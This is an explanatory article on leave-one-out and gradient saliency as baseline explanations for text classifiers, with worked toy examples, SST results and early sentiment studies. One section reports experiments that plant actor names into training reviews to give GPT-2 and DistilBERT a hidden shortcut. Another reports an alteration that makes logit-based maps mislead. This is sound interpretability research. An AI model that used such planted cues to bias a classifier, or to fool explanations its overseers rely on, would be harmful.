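# Leave-one-out by softmax confidence and gradient saliency as baselines for explaining text classifiers

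## Text classifiers, confidence and word importance

Leave-one-out by softmax confidence and gradient saliency are two simple methods for explaining the output of a text classifier, a program that sorts text into classes such as "positive" and "negative". Both score each word by its contribution to the output. Leave-one-out deletes a word and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. Gradient saliency uses the derivative of the output to estimate how sensitive the output is to each word. Researchers drew the first maps of these scores for neural sentiment classifiers in 2015 and 2016, and they still routinely compare newer explanation methods with one or both.

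### From a sentence to a confidence

*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) uses the example "Diane Lane shines in Unfaithful", a line about an actress in a film of that name. The classifier first splits the sentence into tokens: words, punctuation marks and, in newer models, fragments of rare words. A large table stores a vector for each token, called its embedding. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) used embeddings of 300 numbers that other researchers had computed from 100 billion words of news text. The closest neighbour of "bad" in those embeddings was "good", presumably because the two words can appear in the same places in a sentence, but after further training on film reviews it was "terrible".

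The hidden layers of the network then combine the embeddings into a single vector for the whole sentence. A final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, which yields one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the logits for the sentence about Diane Lane are 2.1 for positive and −0.9 for negative, their exponentials are 8.17 and 0.41, so the probability of the positive class is 8.17 / 8.58, or about 0.95. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence. Leave-one-out measures this confidence, although it is a poor guide to how often the model is right because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

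Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, and it changes little once those gaps are large. In the example, doubling the gap from 3 to 6 would raise the confidence only from 0.95 to 0.998. It therefore matters whether an explanation method uses the logit or the confidence. Wallace and colleagues use the probability, while the survey by Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, defines gradient scores on the output before softmax.

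### The models and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Four kinds of model recur in the experiments, and they differ mainly in how their hidden layers combine many embeddings into one vector. A convolutional network slides small filters along the sentence. Each filter computes one number for every window of neighbouring words ("Diane Lane shines", then "Lane shines in"), and the network keeps only each filter's largest number, regardless of where in the sentence it occurred. Kim used 100 filters each for windows of three, four and five words, so the softmax layer receives 300 numbers.

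A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the words of a sentence in order, updating a vector at each word using that word's embedding. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, set how much old content the vector keeps and how much new content it takes in. The vector after the last word represents the sentence. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second pass from right to left. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compares both versions with a plain recurrent network, which has no gates.

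In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) trained a large network on text from books and Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens, replaced most of those with a mask symbol, and trained the network to predict the original tokens from the context on both sides. To turn the network into a classifier, they added one layer of weights, which takes as input the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, and then briefly trained all the weights together on labelled examples.

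Large language models learn to predict the next token, but they can classify text when given a suitable prompt. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did this with GPT-2, an early, small language model. Their prompt contains the review and two options, A for negative and B for positive, and they apply softmax only to the logits of those two letters. This gives the same kind of confidence as the older models do.

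Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, took 11,855 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and used a parser to break them into 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The five-class version of SST labels sentences very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive, and has 8,544 sentences for training, 1,101 for development and 2,210 for testing. The two-class version, often called SST-2, drops the neutral sentences and labels the rest positive or negative, which leaves 6,920, 872 and 1,821 sentences in the same three sets. The sentences average about 19 words.

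| Model | Source | Accuracy, two classes | Accuracy, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Kim | 88.1% | 47.4% |
| LSTM | Li and colleagues | 87.0% | 46.9% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Li and colleagues | 87.8% | 48.8% |
| BERT (larger version) | Devlin and colleagues | 94.9% | not reported |

With five classes, the older models misclassify slightly more than half of their inputs, so an explanation of one of their predictions is more likely than not to explain a mistake.

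### Importance scores and saliency maps

Some classifiers make it possible to tell exactly how much each word contributed. A logistic regression on word counts, for example, gives each word one coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the words present. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) lists some of the largest coefficients in such a model for film reviews. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" count towards the positive class, but so does "spielberg". Among the negative words, "seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films, has a larger coefficient than "failure".

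A neural network has no such list. A word's contribution depends on the words around it and passes through several non-linear layers before reaching the logits. Explanation methods therefore compute a substitute called an importance score, which is a number for each word's part in a single prediction. If the score has a sign, a positive score means the word supports the predicted class and a negative score means it counts against it. A saliency map displays the sentence with each word coloured by its score. These displays are modelled on ones from image recognition, where *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented maps that highlight the parts of a picture most relevant to a given class. Terminology is loose, and Sun and colleagues use "importance", "saliency" and "attribution" to mean the same thing.

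Giving each word a single number is a strong simplification. In one SST sentence, a film "doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". Several of these words are favourable on their own, but the sentence is negative because of how they combine. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that saliency maps depend on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently of each other, which they do not endorse.

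One reason people still want such maps is debugging. Reviews on the film site IMDB often include a rating such as "4/10", which a classifier can use to get the right answer while ignoring the rest of the text. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers sorted IMDB reviews into 20 clusters, using the five words in each review with the highest gradient scores. In the cluster that best matched the ratings, 98% of the reviews contained a rating, and the cluster held 47% of all reviews with ratings. When they clustered by average embedding instead, the figures for the best cluster were only 20% and 10%. The gradient scores thus helped expose a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but that a classifier should not rely on for the task.

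Text classifiers can be used where the stakes are higher than in film reviews. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions flaws and biases that explanations have helped to uncover in medical diagnosis and judicial sentencing, and a European legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. Explanations can also help people who work with a model's predictions judge which ones to trust, and for that purpose it matters a great deal whether the explanations are true.

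### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing.

Eshuijs and colleagues give an example of how a faithful explanation can seem implausible. A reviewer sits down excitedly to watch a film starring Morgan Freeman and falls asleep at once. Suppose a classifier labels this review positive because Freeman's name appeared mostly in favourable reviews during training. A map that highlights "Morgan Freeman" most strongly is faithful to the classifier, but it will look wrong to a reader because an actor's name is not a judgement of the film. A map that highlighted "excitedly" would look more sensible, but it would hide the defect that the developer needs to find.

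This is a realistic failure. Eshuijs and colleagues edited IMDB reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 on the result. With planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, the model correctly classified 69.9% of negative test reviews that kept their original actor, but only 33.4% when the "positive" actor's name replaced the original. Since it still classified a third of these altered reviews correctly, a faithful map of word importance would highlight some other words as well as the name. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading actor. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, found the same weakness in a classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after tying Freeman's name to positive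 reviews and Adam Sandler's to negative ones. Its accuracy was 75.9% on unaltered reviews, 87.0% when the name matched the review's sentiment and 57.4% when it conflicted.

In these experiments the researchers planted the cue themselves, so they know at least part of the right explanation, which usually nobody knows. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who already understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also deny that an explanation is faithful just because it helps people perform better. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, though none of the highlights had anything to do with the classifier's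 reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge taking a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a predicted reoffence at face value.

An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful to a model, since anything simpler than the model must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg would prefer that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness. A common test is to delete the highest-scoring words and see whether the prediction changes. Agreement between a saliency map and the words people mark as important is a different measurement, and Atanasova and colleagues report it separately.

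### What "baseline" means, and why these two methods serve as one

"Baseline" has two meanings in this literature. In most experiments, it means a simple, established method that researchers compare with a new one. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, compare their method with two baselines, the gradient and leave-one-out with softmax confidence. In integrated gradients, an explanation method that averages the gradient along a path of inputs, the baseline is the artificial input where the path starts, often all zeros. Eshuijs and colleagues use both senses in one paragraph, describing integrated gradients under the heading "Baseline Methods" as following a path "from a baseline to the input". From here on, "baseline" refers only to a method, and "reference input" refers to the artificial input or anything else that stands in for an absent word.

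Leave-one-out and the gradient are used as baselines largely because they are convenient. Both apply to a finished classifier and need no extra training. Systems that write explanations in words, by contrast, must learn from example explanations, and explanations based on attention weights require a network with an attention mechanism. LIME, another popular method, also works on a finished classifier, but it fits a small substitute model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Eshuijs and colleagues used 3,000 runs of GPT-2 per review for it. Leave-one-out on a 19-word sentence takes 20 runs, one for the full sentence and one for each deletion. The gradient takes one forward run and one backward run, and software for training neural networks already provides the backward run.

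Either method takes a few lines of code, which work with little change for a convolutional network, an LSTM or BERT. Gradient saliency requires access to the model's weights, whereas leave-one-out needs only the output probabilities, so it also works on a model hosted on a remote server that returns them.

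## Both methods computed on one sentence

The sentence "a terribly charming film" and a toy classifier with two classes are enough to show how both methods work and where they disagree. On its own, "terribly" counts against a film, but in front of "charming" it only means "very". The toy classifier has a gate for each of these two words, a number that is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. If $t$ is the gate of "terribly" and $c$ the gate of "charming", the logit of the positive class is

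$$s = -2t + 3c + 3tc$$

The last term is an interaction, which adds 3 only if both words are present. "A" and "film" have no effect, and the negative class always has a logit of 0. Softmax then reduces to the sigmoid function, $p = \sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and the four possible inputs give these results:

| Input | Logit $s$ | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| a terribly charming film | 4 | 0.982 |
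| a charming film | 3 | 0.953 |
| a terribly film | −2 | 0.119 |
| a film | 0 | 0.500 |

### Leave-one-out

Wallace and colleagues define the importance of the word $w_i$ as

$$g(w_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x$ is the sentence, $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without $w_i$, $y$ is the class the model predicts for the full sentence, and $f$ is the softmax confidence in that class. In the toy model, "terribly" scores 0.982 − 0.953 = 0.029 and "charming" scores 0.982 − 0.119 = 0.863. Without "charming", the prediction flips to negative, but the formula still uses the confidence in "positive", the original class.

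"Terribly" gets a positive score although it is worth −2 by itself, because leave-one-out only compares the full sentence with versions that lack one word. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, relate this kind of score to the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages a word's effect over the sets of other words that could be present. Leave-one-out uses only the largest set, the rest of the sentence. In the toy model, "terribly" changes the logit by −2 when "charming" is absent and by +1 when it is present, so its Shapley value is −0.5. For "charming" the two effects are 3 and 6, so its Shapley value is 4.5. Leave-one-out would therefore colour "terribly" as positive, and the Shapley value would colour it as negative. Leave-one-out better reflects how the word works in this sentence, while the Shapley value also reflects how the model treats the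 word elsewhere.

### Gradient × input

Gradient methods estimate the effect of removing a word without actually removing it. Suppose that the embedding $v_i$ of one word changes by a small vector $d$ while the other embeddings stay the same. The first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the output as a straight-line function near its current value, gives

$$f(v_i + d) \approx f(v_i) + \nabla_i f \cdot d$$

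The gradient $\nabla_i f$ is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each component of the embedding. Choosing $d = -v_i$ turns the embedding into the zero vector, and rearranging the terms gives

$$f(v_i) - f(0) \approx \nabla_i f \cdot v_i$$

The right-hand side is gradient × input. Wallace and colleagues present it as an approximation to removing the word, as does *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018). But the left-hand side is the effect of setting the embedding to zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes for inputs in general. Gradient × input therefore approximates occlusion with a zero vector, which is a different operation from leave-one-out by deletion.

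In a real network, deleting a word and zeroing its embedding can have different effects. Deleting "terribly" puts "a charming film" in one window of a three-word convolutional filter, while zeroing its embedding keeps "a" and "charming" two places apart. An LSTM makes one fewer update after a deletion, but a zero vector still triggers an update, driven by the previous state and the layer's bias terms. In BERT, a deletion moves every later word one position earlier. The toy model has no word order, so closing a gate is equivalent to both operations. Later experiments would need to measure how much the choice of reference input matters in practice.

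There is a second way to derive the same score. If a gate $a$ multiplies the embedding, the chain rule gives the derivative of $f(a v_i)$ at $a = 1$ as $\nabla_i f \cdot v_i$. Wallace and colleagues arrive at it by differentiating with respect to the word's one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the word's place and zeros everywhere else. That 1 acts as the gate. In the toy model, gradient × input is thus simply the derivative with respect to $t$ or $c$:

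$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial t} = -2 + 3c = 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial c} = 3 + 3t = 6$$

The chain rule gives the gradient of the confidence by multiplying both by the slope of the sigmoid, $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0177 at $p = 0.982$.

| Method | "terribly" | "charming" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on the confidence | 0.029 | 0.863 |
| Gradient × input on the confidence | 0.018 | 0.106 |
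| Leave-one-out on the logit | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient × input on the logit | 1 | 6 |

The two methods agree exactly on the logit because $s$ changes linearly with each gate when the other is fixed. They need not agree in a trained network. The logit scores add up to 7, but the two words together raise the logit by only 4, from 0 for "a film" to 4 for the full sentence. Each word's score includes the whole interaction of 3, so the sum counts it twice. In a linear model, which has no interactions, gradient × input scores add up to the total change.

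The estimate can be good enough even when its values are inaccurate. Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from a text. They used gradient × input to find that word because a search by actual deletion picked the same words. This procedure only requires the two methods to agree on which word matters least, not on how much each word matters.

### Turning a vector into one score

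The gradient for a single word is a vector, with 300 components in a network like Kim's, but a saliency map assigns each word a single number. One way to reduce the vector to a number is to take its dot product with the word's embedding, though several other methods are in use. As a simplified example, a word might have the three-component embedding (1, −1, 2), and the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding might be (0.6, 0.2, −0.3).

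| Rule | Formula | Score | Has a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $\nabla_i f \cdot v_i$ | −0.20 | yes |
| Gradient norm | $\lVert \nabla_i f \rVert_2$ | 0.70 | no |
| Squared gradient norm | $\lVert \nabla_i f \rVert_2^2$ | 0.49 | no |
| Mean of the components | $\frac{1}{D}\sum_d \partial f / \partial v_{i,d}$ | 0.17 | yes |
| Mean of the absolute components | $\frac{1}{D}\sum_d \lvert \partial f / \partial v_{i,d} \rvert$ | 0.37 | no |

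The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared components. It equals the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a tiny distance in any direction. The norm therefore measures sensitivity, and it can be large even if the word as it stands contributes nothing. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) uses the squared norm, which ranks words the same way but exaggerates the differences between them. Li and colleagues start from the same Taylor expansion as above but take the absolute value of each derivative, so their scores have no sign either.

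Another limitation of the norm is that, with two classes, gradient norms computed on the confidence give the same map for both. The confidence in "negative" is one minus the confidence in "positive", so their gradients point in opposite directions but have the same length.

The mean of the components has a sign, but the sign is hard to interpret. It describes the effect of increasing every component of the embedding by the same amount, and nothing about an embedding makes that direction special. If one rotated the embedding space and adjusted the network's first layer to compensate, the classifier's outputs, the gradient norm and gradient × input would all stay the same, but the mean would change. Atanasova and colleagues compute both the mean and the norm, for the plain gradient and for the component-by-component product of the gradient and the embedding. The mean of those products is the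 dot product divided by the number of components, which is gradient × input on a different scale. Taking their norm removes the sign. In the example, the norm would be 0.87, while the dot product is −0.20. Atanasova and colleagues also find that the variants perform very differently in tests, which are covered in the comparison of methods on BERT.

Gradient × input also depends on an arbitrary choice, the position of zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two classifiers of handwritten digit images that give identical outputs, one taking pixel values between 0 and 1 and the other taking the same values shifted to between −1 and 0. The plain gradient gave identical maps for both, but gradient × input did not. The equivalent for text would be to add one vector $m$ to all the embeddings and have the first layer subtract it. Every gradient × input score would then change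 by $\nabla_i f \cdot m$, although the classifier would treat every sentence exactly as before. Occlusion with a zero vector also depends on the position of zero, but deletion doesn't, because no vector takes the word's place.

Software libraries also use the name "saliency" for different computations. In Captum, a library of explanation methods, Saliency returns the absolute values of the gradient by default, so even their mean has no sign. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer library for language models, whose Saliency method multiplies the gradient by the embedding by default. If a paper reports "saliency" scores without giving a formula, they may come from either computation.

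When a model splits a rare word into several tokens, deletion can remove them all at once, but a gradient method scores each token separately and then has to combine the scores. Interpreto averages them by default and can also use the sum, maximum or minimum. If a word has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, its importance is 0.2 by the mean and 0.6 by the sum, a large enough difference to change its rank.

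### Computing cost

Leave-one-out takes one forward pass per word and one for the full text, so it needs more computation as texts get longer, while the gradient always takes two passes. The difference is small for a sentence from SST but not for a full film review. The reviews in one of Atanasova and colleagues' datasets average 835 tokens, so leave-one-out averages 836 passes per review.

Each pass also takes longer on a longer text, because an LSTM has to process every remaining word. Arras and colleagues therefore give the amount of computation as proportional to the square of the text's length for occlusion, and to twice the length for the gradient. For 835 tokens, that is about 697,000 steps compared with 1,670. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives a similar count for any network, with the number of examples times the number of features for occlusion and only the number of examples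 for gradients. A graphics processor can handle many of the shortened texts in one batch because they do not depend on each other, which reduces the waiting time but not the amount of computation.

### Saturation

In the toy model, the gradient of the confidence gives "charming" a score of 0.106, about an eighth of the 0.863 by which the confidence falls when the word is deleted. The gradient is so small because the sigmoid saturates. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as the confidence approaches 1. At this sentence's confidence of 0.982, the slope is 0.0177. Deleting "charming" takes the logit from 4 to −2, across the steepest part of the curve, but the gradient uses only the slope at the starting point. Deleting "terribly" only moves the logit from 4 to 3, so the gradient's estimate of 0.018 is closer to the actual drop of 0.029.

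Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature at the starting point, raises the estimate for "charming" to only 0.41, still less than half the true value. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the slope along a whole path. Sarpong and Commey describe gradient × input as integrated gradients with a single step and a reference input of zero.

The gradient's estimate gets worse as the model becomes more confident. If all three coefficients in the toy model were twice as large, the full sentence would have a logit of 8 and a confidence of 0.9997. Deleting "charming" would then lower the confidence by 0.98, but the word's gradient score would be 0.004. A tiny gradient of the confidence can therefore mean either that a word has no influence or that the model is very confident in its prediction.

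Using the logit removes the saturation that comes from softmax, but networks can also saturate internally, because the gates of an LSTM are sigmoids too. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) examines this in networks with hand-set weights, so that how they reach their outputs is known. Increasing the saturation of one such network lowered the scores that three gradient-based methods gave to the "a" in the input "accb" and raised the scores they gave to the "b". Integrated gradients was much more resistant to this than gradient × input. Internal saturation is more serious because it changes the relative importance of the inputs, whereas saturation in a final two-class softmax layer multiplies the gradients of all the words by the same small number.

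### Redundancy

Leave-one-out measures the actual fall in confidence, but saturation also affects it when several words support the same prediction. Suppose "charming" and "delightful" each independently add 4 to the positive logit. The logit is 8 with both words, 4 with either one and 0 with neither.

| Words present | Logit | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| both | 8 | 0.9997 |
| one | 4 | 0.982 |
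| neither | 0 | 0.500 |

Removing either word alone lowers the confidence by 0.018, and removing both lowers it by 0.50. Each score correctly describes one deletion, but the two scores add up to less than a thirteenth of the joint effect. The gradient of the confidence is even smaller, at 0.0013 per word. Applied to the logit, both methods give each word a score of 4, and the scores add up to the joint effect of 8.

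Wallace and colleagues divide every score by the total for the sentence before drawing their maps, which would hide the problem here. Each word's share would be one half, and the map would look the same as if each deletion had lowered the confidence by 0.25. The raw scores better indicate whether redundancy might be present.

Redundancy can also arise in the network rather than in softmax, in which case using the logit instead of the softmax confidence does not help. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives an example with two inputs whose combined effect stops growing once their sum exceeds 1. If both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each. Setting either one to 0 leaves the sum at 1 and the output unchanged, so leave-one-out also gives zero. Both must be removed to show that the output depends on them. A sentiment classifier would behave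 the same way if it had a hidden unit that detects praise and one favourable word were enough to activate that unit fully.

### With two classes, the ranking stays the same

Saturation makes confidence scores smaller, which raises the question of whether it also puts words in the wrong order. If there are only two classes, it does not. Let $s$ be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other class, and let $s_{-i}$ be the same difference after the deletion of word $i$. Some systems divide all logits by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme, and ordinary softmax has $T = 1$. The leave-one-out score is then

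$$g(w_i) = \sigma(s/T) - \sigma(s_{-i}/T)$$

The first term is the same for every word in the sentence. Since $\sigma$ always increases with its input and $T$ is positive, word $i$ scores higher than word $j$ exactly when $s_{-i} < s_{-j}$. This is equivalent to $s - s_{-i} > s - s_{-j}$, so leave-one-out ranks the words the same way whether it uses the logit difference or the probability at any temperature. The signs also agree, since both scores are positive whenever $s_{-i} < s$.

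The result for the gradient is stronger. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_i\, \sigma(s/T) = \frac{p(1-p)}{T}\, \nabla_i s, \qquad p = \sigma(s/T)$$

The fraction is the same for every word, so dividing each score by the sentence total cancels it. The normalised map is therefore exactly the same for the probability, at any temperature, as for the logit difference. This holds for both gradient × input and the gradient norm. In the toy model, "terribly" has one seventh of the total importance and "charming" six sevenths in every case.

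After normalisation, the leave-one-out maps for the logit and the confidence rank the words in the same order but colour them differently. "Terribly" again has one seventh of the total (14%) on the logit map, but only 3% on the confidence map. Wallace and colleagues count a word as highlighted if its share is at least 5%, so "terribly" would be highlighted on the logit map and blank on the confidence map. Raising the temperature to 4 would increase its share on the confidence map to 13%.

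Wallace and colleagues tried to correct for overconfidence with temperature scaling, which picks the temperature at which confidence best matches accuracy on held-out data, but the leave-one-out maps did not improve. They attribute this to the single temperature lowering confidence for full and shortened sentences alike. On a two-class dataset, such as the version of SST they used, changing the temperature cannot change how the words rank, so it could only have changed the strength of the colours.

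The proof covers only how words rank within one sentence, so saturation can still distort comparisons between sentences, for instance when someone averages a word's raw scores over a dataset. It also assumes exact arithmetic. Once the logit difference exceeds about 17, the usual 32-bit numbers round the confidence to exactly 1, and the computed gradient can be zero for every word. With three or more classes, the confidence depends on several logit differences at once, so the ranking can change, as a test on five-class sentiment will show.

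### Shifting the logits

The result above is about the difference between the logits. Many experiments instead use the logit of the predicted class alone, and that number has a defect that neither the difference nor the confidence shares. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add any function $h(x)$ of the input to all the logits without changing the classifier's probabilities. The added factor $e^{h(x)}$ cancels:

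$$\frac{e^{z_c + h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + h(x)}} = \frac{e^{h(x)}\, e^{z_c}}{e^{h(x)} \sum_k e^{z_k}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The gradient of the logit changes from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla h$, and since $h$ can be anything, so can the resulting map. The gradient of the probability stays the same. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show this from the derivative of softmax:

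$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big( \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k \Big)$$

If we add $\nabla h$ to every logit gradient, the first term in the brackets changes by $\nabla h$. The sum also changes by $\nabla h$, because the probabilities $p_k$ add up to 1, so the two changes cancel.

Suppose that "film" added 5 to both logits in the toy model. No prediction would change, but a map based on the positive logit would give "film" a score of 5, nearly as much as "charming". Suppose instead that "charming", on top of its existing effect, subtracted 8 from both logits. The full sentence would have logits of −4 for positive and −8 for negative, and the confidence would still be 0.982. Deleting "charming" would raise the positive logit from −4 to −2 but lower the confidence from 0.982 to 0.119. Both methods would give "charming" a score of −2 when applied to the positive logit, and so mark the word that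 decides the prediction as evidence against it.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the same thing on a real image classifier. After an alteration that preserved the network's probabilities, maps based on the logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, whatever class the network assigned, while maps based on the probabilities did not change. The alteration was deliberate, but Lerma and Lucas argue that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients.

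It is less clear how often that happens. Srinivas and Fleuret find it puzzling that logit gradients look so informative in normally trained networks, since the classifier's probabilities don't require them to be. They suggest that the logits also reflect how typical an input is of each class. Training image classifiers to strengthen this connection made their gradient maps more explanatory, and weakening it had the opposite effect. If text classifiers behave similarly, deleting a word could lower a logit just because the remaining words form an odd sentence. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that tests based on deleting parts of an input measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit.

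Researchers differ on whether to use logits or probabilities. Arras and colleagues define occlusion both ways, by the change in the logit and by the change in the probability. Poché and colleagues made logits the default in Interpreto because softmax couples the classes, and Interpreto's *Occlusion* measures softmax confidence only if the user selects it. Because of this coupling, a word that lowers the negative logit and leaves the positive one unchanged will raise the confidence in "positive". The word does affect the decision, since a classifier chooses between classes by comparing their logits, but a map of the positive logit would give it a score of zero. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, which may do better with logits. They also suggest using the logarithm of the probability. With two classes, its gradient is $(1-p)\nabla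 s$, which still shrinks as the confidence approaches 1.

For a two-class model, the logit difference avoids both problems. It stays the same when the same function is added to both logits, and it does not flatten out when the model is confident. In a classifier with a single sigmoid output, the output's logit is this difference. Leave-one-out can also recover it from a remote model that returns only probabilities, because $s = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. For the toy sentence this gives $\ln(0.982/0.018) = 4$, but the calculation fails if the server rounds the probability to 1.00.

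## The first word-importance maps for sentiment, 2015 and 2016

Gradient saliency and leave-one-out both have forerunners in image recognition. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* ranks pixels by the size of the derivative of the class score. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. That probability dropped sharply when the square hid a Pomeranian's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the dog's ball was still visible.

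Jiwei Li of Stanford University led two studies that applied these ideas to sentiment classifiers, one using derivatives and the other erasure. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, had already applied gradients to text, using them to pick out the most important sentences of IMDB reviews. A separate, simpler classifier scored 82.7% on the top fifth of each review's sentences, compared with 83.0% on full reviews and 73.2% on a random fifth. The selected sentences clearly conveyed the sentiment, but testing them with a second classifier cannot show that the original network relied on them.

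### First-derivative saliency

Li and colleagues call their absolute derivatives first-derivative saliency and compute them for the correct class. Their embeddings had 60 components, so each map is a grid with one row per word and 60 columns. They did not combine the values in a row into a single score for the word. Arras, Montavon and colleagues later did this by summing the squared derivatives, in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017).

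The study's heatmaps for intensified and negated phrases show the values of the hidden representation rather than word importance. Adding "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly" strengthened a few components, while negation reversed some of them. In a two-dimensional plot of the representations, "not bad" lay closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. "I like the movie" moved towards the negative region when a complaint followed, but "I hate the movie" stayed negative when praise followed.

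The saliency maps cover three sentences, all containing "hate". For "I hate the movie", "hate" had the highest saliency in all three models (a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM). The LSTM's map was sharper than the plain network's, and the bidirectional LSTM's was the sharpest, with almost no saliency on the other words. In the longer "I hate the movie I saw last night", "hate" still stood out, but in the plain network, words unrelated to sentiment also had high saliency. Li and colleagues credit the LSTMs' gates with filtering out irrelevant information.

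The third sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", exposed a problem with the method. The plain network's map highlighted only the second clause, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave it "though the plot is interesting" alone, it classified that clause as positive with high confidence. The network must therefore have used the first clause, which its map left almost blank.

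Saturation could produce such a map. For example, a hidden unit might update by $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$ at words it does not react to. Once "hate" has pushed the unit close to 1, it settles at about 0.995, so at the end of the sentence it still retains the effect of the negative clause. But each later word multiplies the derivative with respect to "hate" by about 0.03, so the derivative soon approaches zero. Li and colleagues did not establish whether this happened in their network. They concluded more generally that first derivatives are only a rough approximation and may be inadequate for highly non-linear cases.

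Other researchers soon adopted the method. In *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, Aubakirova and Bansal (2016) drew the same kind of map for a convolutional network that judged whether Wikipedia requests were polite. In one request, "help" stood out much more than "please" or "could you". They suggest that asking for help reduces social distance. But the map uses absolute derivatives, which have no sign, so it doesn't show whether "help" made the network judge the request as more or less polite.

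### Representation erasure

In December 2016, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, objected that the earlier saliency method relied on an "overly strong assumption": that the decision score is a linear combination of the input features. They proposed erasing part of the input or of a hidden layer and measuring the effect directly. If $p$ is the probability of the correct label for the full text and $p_{-w}$ the probability after erasing the word $w$, the word's importance is the relative change in the log-likelihood:

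$$I(w) = \frac{\log p_{-w} - \log p}{\log p} = \frac{\log p_{-w}}{\log p} - 1$$

The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the paper's tables use this version, in which helpful words score above zero. The ranking uses the average score for a word that occurs in several test examples.

The confidence difference that Wallace and colleagues later used is simply $p - p_{-w}$ for the predicted class. The two measures can disagree about which of two words matters more when the words come from different sentences:

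| Probability of the correct label, before and after erasure | Fall in probability | Relative change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.04 | 4.1 |
| 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| 0.60 → 0.95 | −0.35 | −0.90 |
| 0.10 → 0.79 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

The relative measure cannot fall below −1 but has no upper limit, and a small loss of confidence can produce a large score if the model was initially nearly certain. Within a single sentence that the model classifies correctly, both measures rank the words identically because $p$ is the same for every word.

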